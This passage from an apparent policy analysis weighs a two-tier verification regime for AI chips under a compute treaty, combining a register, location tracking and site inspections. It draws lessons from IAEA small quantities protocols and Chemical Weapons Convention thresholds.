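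An incomplete register of chip locations is the most likely way for both methods to fail together. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register, while only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes consolidation. If a chipmaker left 1,000 chips off its records, tracking would show no missed check-ins and inspectors would find no serial numbers missing. Informers or satellites might still reveal the chips. At declared sites, the power accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose might also reveal them, by comparing a building's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, so another thousand would add a noticeable 0.7 megawatts.

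Copied keys could also defeat both tiers if inspectors identified chips only by their signed replies. To keep the checks independent, inspectors would have to count the chips and read their serial numbers as well.

The design of the chips matters too. Ansari compares a single security processor in a tamper-proof case with thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip. The single processor is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure. The scattered circuits provide redundancy, though each one is exposed. Neither design would help if the key that signs the chips' licences leaked.

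Some equipment for declared sites would not depend on the chips' keys. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A device would compute hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of all the traffic and send only these to the verifier. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random picks would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

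The taps would make it harder for a declared site to cooperate secretly with small clusters elsewhere, since any data the site exchanged with those clusters would have to pass through the taps. The design has not been built, and it does not cover undeclared chips.

### Two alarms or one

Independent checks help only if officials will act on either one alone. Governments worried about false alarms might require both a missed check-in and an intelligence report before approving an inspection. With the invented rates, only 20% of the warehouse schemes would then lead to an inspection, fewer than with either check alone. The Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft could end up requiring both, because one reluctant member can hold out for more evidence.

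### Covering the same chips twice

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, including security features in the chips, sensors in data centres and interviews with staff. Each full layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, and all six cover the same large clusters, so one layer can make up for another's failure. A two-tier regime checks each chip mainly in one way, so it has that redundancy only where the parties deliberately make the tiers overlap.

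One cheap way to overlap the two methods would be to keep sending location checks to chips in declared sites. If someone removed chips between inspections, the missed replies might reveal it before the next count.

Random visits to small owners would cost more, but they may be unavoidable. Baker and colleagues say that chips whose protection reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it need random inspections, so that somebody sees the signs. Suppose 250 universities owned the 50,000 dispersed chips, with 200 each. A random sample of 300 chips would usually catch tampering with 1% of the 50,000, but inspectors would have to visit about 175 campuses to examine it. Visiting fewer campuses and checking more chips at each would save travel, but could miss tampering concentrated in a few places.

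### Strengths that carry over

If someone learned to forge the chips' replies, a two-tier regime would lose track of the dispersed chips but not of those in large sites. This advantage over tracking alone depends only on inspectors and an honest register.

Tracking could also narrow the search for hidden clusters. A chip that sends a fresh, genuine reply from Toronto each week is not in a warehouse in Texas, so investigators could set aside the chips that reply and concentrate on the rest. Missed check-ins would give them names and dates to start from. But this depends on secure keys. Forged replies would be worse than none, because investigators would set aside chips they should be looking for.

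Inspectors at declared sites could test the chips' reports, because they know where those chips are and can measure power use and network traffic with their own instruments. If location checks placed a known data hall 300 km from its real position, the verifier would learn how much to trust the same checks elsewhere. Inspectors could also compare a new meter's readings with the electricity the chips had used. These tests would show whether a design works, but not whether a particular university had tampered with its chips, since a cheater would have every reason to alter only chips outside the declared sites.

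Controls on large clusters also limit what a violator can gain from small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a developer with a small secret data centre would still want to use the large monitored ones, because they hold most of the computing power. If inspectors reviewed training code at those sites, the developer could not easily use a secretly invented method there. The same would apply to a laboratory that developed a forbidden technique on 900 registered chips and then wanted to use it on 20,000. But inspectors would not see the original research or any training that stayed on the small cluster.

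### Weaknesses that carry over

Owners would still have a reason to stay just below the line. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids them to break up clusters to evade the rules, but that ban would not cover a company that simply stopped buying chips before reaching the line. An accurate register would at least show many owners just below it. The parties could also make the change at the line less abrupt by making random visits more likely for larger owners, so that an owner with 900 chips could expect a visit in most years and an owner with 50 would almost never get one.

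Compared with keeping nearly all chips at inspected sites, the combination loses the most on mid-sized clusters. It would track clusters of several hundred chips, which satellites can't pick out, instead of inspecting them, even though they could break a strict cap within weeks.

The two tiers would also need the same definition of a cluster. A register lists owners, site inspectors look at buildings, and location checks show only the region. Suppose a company has 600 chips in each of two buildings 2 km apart, joined by private fibre. These are two small clusters if judged by building, but one cluster of 1,200 chips if judged by network. The tracking staff would see 1,200 replies from the right city and find nothing wrong, while the site inspectors might assume that the tracking staff were handling the case. People could also disagree about the definition in a regime with one kind of check,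 but there would not be two teams each leaving the case to the other. The parties could close this gap by inspecting doubtful cases until the owner showed that the buildings held separate clusters.

Rahman describes a violation that combines chips from different sources. Newer training methods can use several kinds of chip at once, so an evader could add old unregistered hardware to a tracked cluster. For example, 900 registered H100s and 600 unregistered A100s would amount to about 1,100 H100-equivalents, but the register would list only the 900 H100s, which is a legal number. Baker and colleagues' safety margin, which halves each check's threshold, would catch this case by lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 500. It would also subject more honest owners to inspection.

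The table shows what each effect depends on.

| Effect of combining the tiers | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Forged replies can hide only dispersed chips | Honest register, inspectors at large sites |
| Inspectors test the chips' reports with their own instruments | Access to declared sites |
| Inspectors find forbidden methods when a developer moves to a large cluster | Access to training code |
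| Officials notice owners crowding below the line | Honest register |
| Missed check-ins reveal that chips have left | Keys the owner can't copy |
| Investigators can set aside chips that answer | Keys the owner can't copy |
| Officials detect a forbidden run on small clusters that never move | Meters the owner can't alter |

Until chipmakers can protect keys and meters from a government, the last three effects will be useful mainly against companies and smugglers.

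### Nuclear inspections and the small quantities protocols

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with a lighter tier of inspection. Countries that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons normally report their nuclear material to the agency and admit its inspectors. Many of these countries have almost no nuclear material, so in the early 1970s the agency introduced the small quantities protocol. A country qualified if its holdings stayed under set limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium, and it had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. The protocol suspended most of the detailed safeguards for as long as the country qualified.

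The 1974 version of the small quantities protocol suspended too many rules. The IAEA explained in 2005 that countries could hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) reports that the suspended rules included the initial report of a country's material and the inspections that could have checked it. The agency therefore could not verify that a country qualified for the lighter treatment, and in effect agreed to it unless something raised doubts about the country's eligibility.

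In June 2005, while the agency's governing board was discussing this weakness, Saudi Arabia signed a protocol. The Arms Control Association reported that the IAEA was then investigating Saudi Arabia, among other countries, as a possible customer of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear official Abdul Qadeer Khan. A country under investigation could therefore choose the arrangement that gave inspectors the fewest rights, though none of this shows that Saudi Arabia was hiding anything.

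In September 2005 the IAEA's board kept the protocols but tightened them. The changes appear in the agency's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006). Countries with an existing or planned nuclear facility no longer qualify. Countries that still qualify must report their nuclear material at the start, and the agency may inspect them. They must also give notice before exceeding the limits and as soon as they decide to build a facility. The requirements are still light, since most of the detailed procedures stay suspended and a country can combine its routine reports into one a year.

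The lower tier for AI chips would also need a full initial declaration and a right to visit. Otherwise, the verifier would have to take the owner's word for which tier applied, because a location check can't show that an owner with 300 registered chips has no others, just as the old protocol couldn't show that a country held only a little uranium.

Tightening the rules later was slow. In 2005, 76 countries had protocols in force, and the agency had to contact them about changing the texts. In 2022, Mayhew and Pirnavskaia were still giving countries reasons to amend or give up their protocols. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by letting the parties tighten the lower tier for all owners at once.

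The comparison with nuclear safeguards breaks down in two ways. Small quantities protocols sort whole countries, so a country in the lighter tier doesn't also have large declared facilities. A two-tier AI regime would sort clusters within each country, and a government could use both kinds. More importantly, a country below the nuclear limits can't make a bomb from its small stock of plutonium by waiting, but a cluster below the dividing line can break the compute cap by running long enough. Its owner therefore needs repeated checks even if the number of chips never changes.

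### Tonnage thresholds in the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model in one respect, because it sorts industrial sites instead of countries. Its Annex on Chemicals groups chemicals into schedules by danger and commercial use, and its Verification Annex sets separate thresholds for reporting and inspection. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large amounts, a plant site is subject to reporting above 30 tonnes a year and to routine inspection above 200 tonnes. For most Schedule 2 chemicals, which are more sensitive, the thresholds are 1 and 10 tonnes.

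An AI treaty could also set a low size threshold for registering clusters and a higher one for inspecting them. The inspection threshold could vary by type of cluster, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's does by type of chemical. Clusters with slow links between chips, which are suited to running models, might be allowed outside declared sites at sizes that would require inspection if the links were fast.

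The convention counts each plant site separately, defining a site as one or more plants in one location under one operator's control. A company with small plants in ten towns therefore has ten sites, each of which might fall below the thresholds. This rule would cause more problems in an AI treaty, because chips in ten towns can work on the same model without anyone moving them.

The convention has a fallback for small sites, the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any place in another member's territory, whatever its size, and the Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. The council that Scher and colleagues propose would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so small sites would have much weaker coverage than the chemical precedent suggests. The chemical version is also largely untested, since no member requested a challenge inspection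 in the convention's first 25 years.

Limits in tonnes of a chemical, like limits in kilotons, are a poor guide to how long a size threshold for clusters could last, because a chemical doesn't become more poisonous each year. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for technical changes than for full amendments, and suggest that their proposed agreement could include one too. An AI treaty would need to use it far more often.

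### Consolidating first and raising the line later

The parties could avoid relying on weak tracking by introducing the tiers in sequence. They would first bring nearly all chips into declared sites and develop secure tracking there. If the tracking worked, they would raise the size threshold for declared sites and let small owners keep chips on their own premises again.

Scher and colleagues come close to this, since they accept that better chip security might one day replace consolidation. They consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for developing mechanisms that could withstand a government cheating in secret. They are optimistic that existing chips could be upgraded in a further one to two years if governments were already tracking them. Their timetable includes some tracking from the start, since any chip that received a performance or security update on the first day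 would also have to accept location tracking.

Consolidation would make secure tracking easier to introduce. While the chips were in declared sites, inspectors from both sides could record their serial numbers and measure the manufacturing differences that Tee and Happel use as fingerprints. They could also watch technicians install new keys, so a Chinese verifier would not have to worry about who had copies of the old ones. Before raising the line, each government could have its own laboratories try to forge the chips' replies. Baker and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial testing, along with pilot programmes.

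Small owners would bear most of the burden. A university that gave up 200 H100s in 2027 might get permission to bring them back only when they were nearly obsolete, so the sequence would mainly protect its right to buy new machines. The university also couldn't be sure that the line would ever rise, because either government could block the change. The draft calls for a review conference every three years, which would be a natural time to decide, but its limits are deliberately hard to relax.

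Improvements in training methods create a deeper conflict, because the line would need to fall over time and the sequence would raise it. Suppose the line rose from 16 chips to 1,000 after three years, while training efficiency improved threefold a year. A cluster just below the new line could then train in about ten hours a model that 16 chips would have needed two years to train at the start. Location checks could not justify such a change, however secure they were, and the parties would need meters or licences that could stop a run within hours. Even if research restrictions had kept efficiency constant, the same cluster would need only 12 days to train the model.

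A looser agreement could start with both tiers and tighten later. Under a cap of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 chips would need 16 years at today's efficiency. If efficiency tripled each year, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about seven months after three years of progress, and in about ten weeks after four. Engineers would have roughly three years to make tracking secure, which is within the range that Scher and colleagues give for development alone. If they were late, governments would have to lower the size threshold for inspected sites and bring in the small clusters they had left dispersed. The register would help find the honest owners, but anyone planning to cheat would have had three years to prepare.

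The treaty would need to state in advance what happens if secure tracking isn't ready by a certain date. It could lower the line automatically unless both governments agreed that the chips had passed their tests. Without such a rule, either government could keep the lighter tier in place by refusing to change it.
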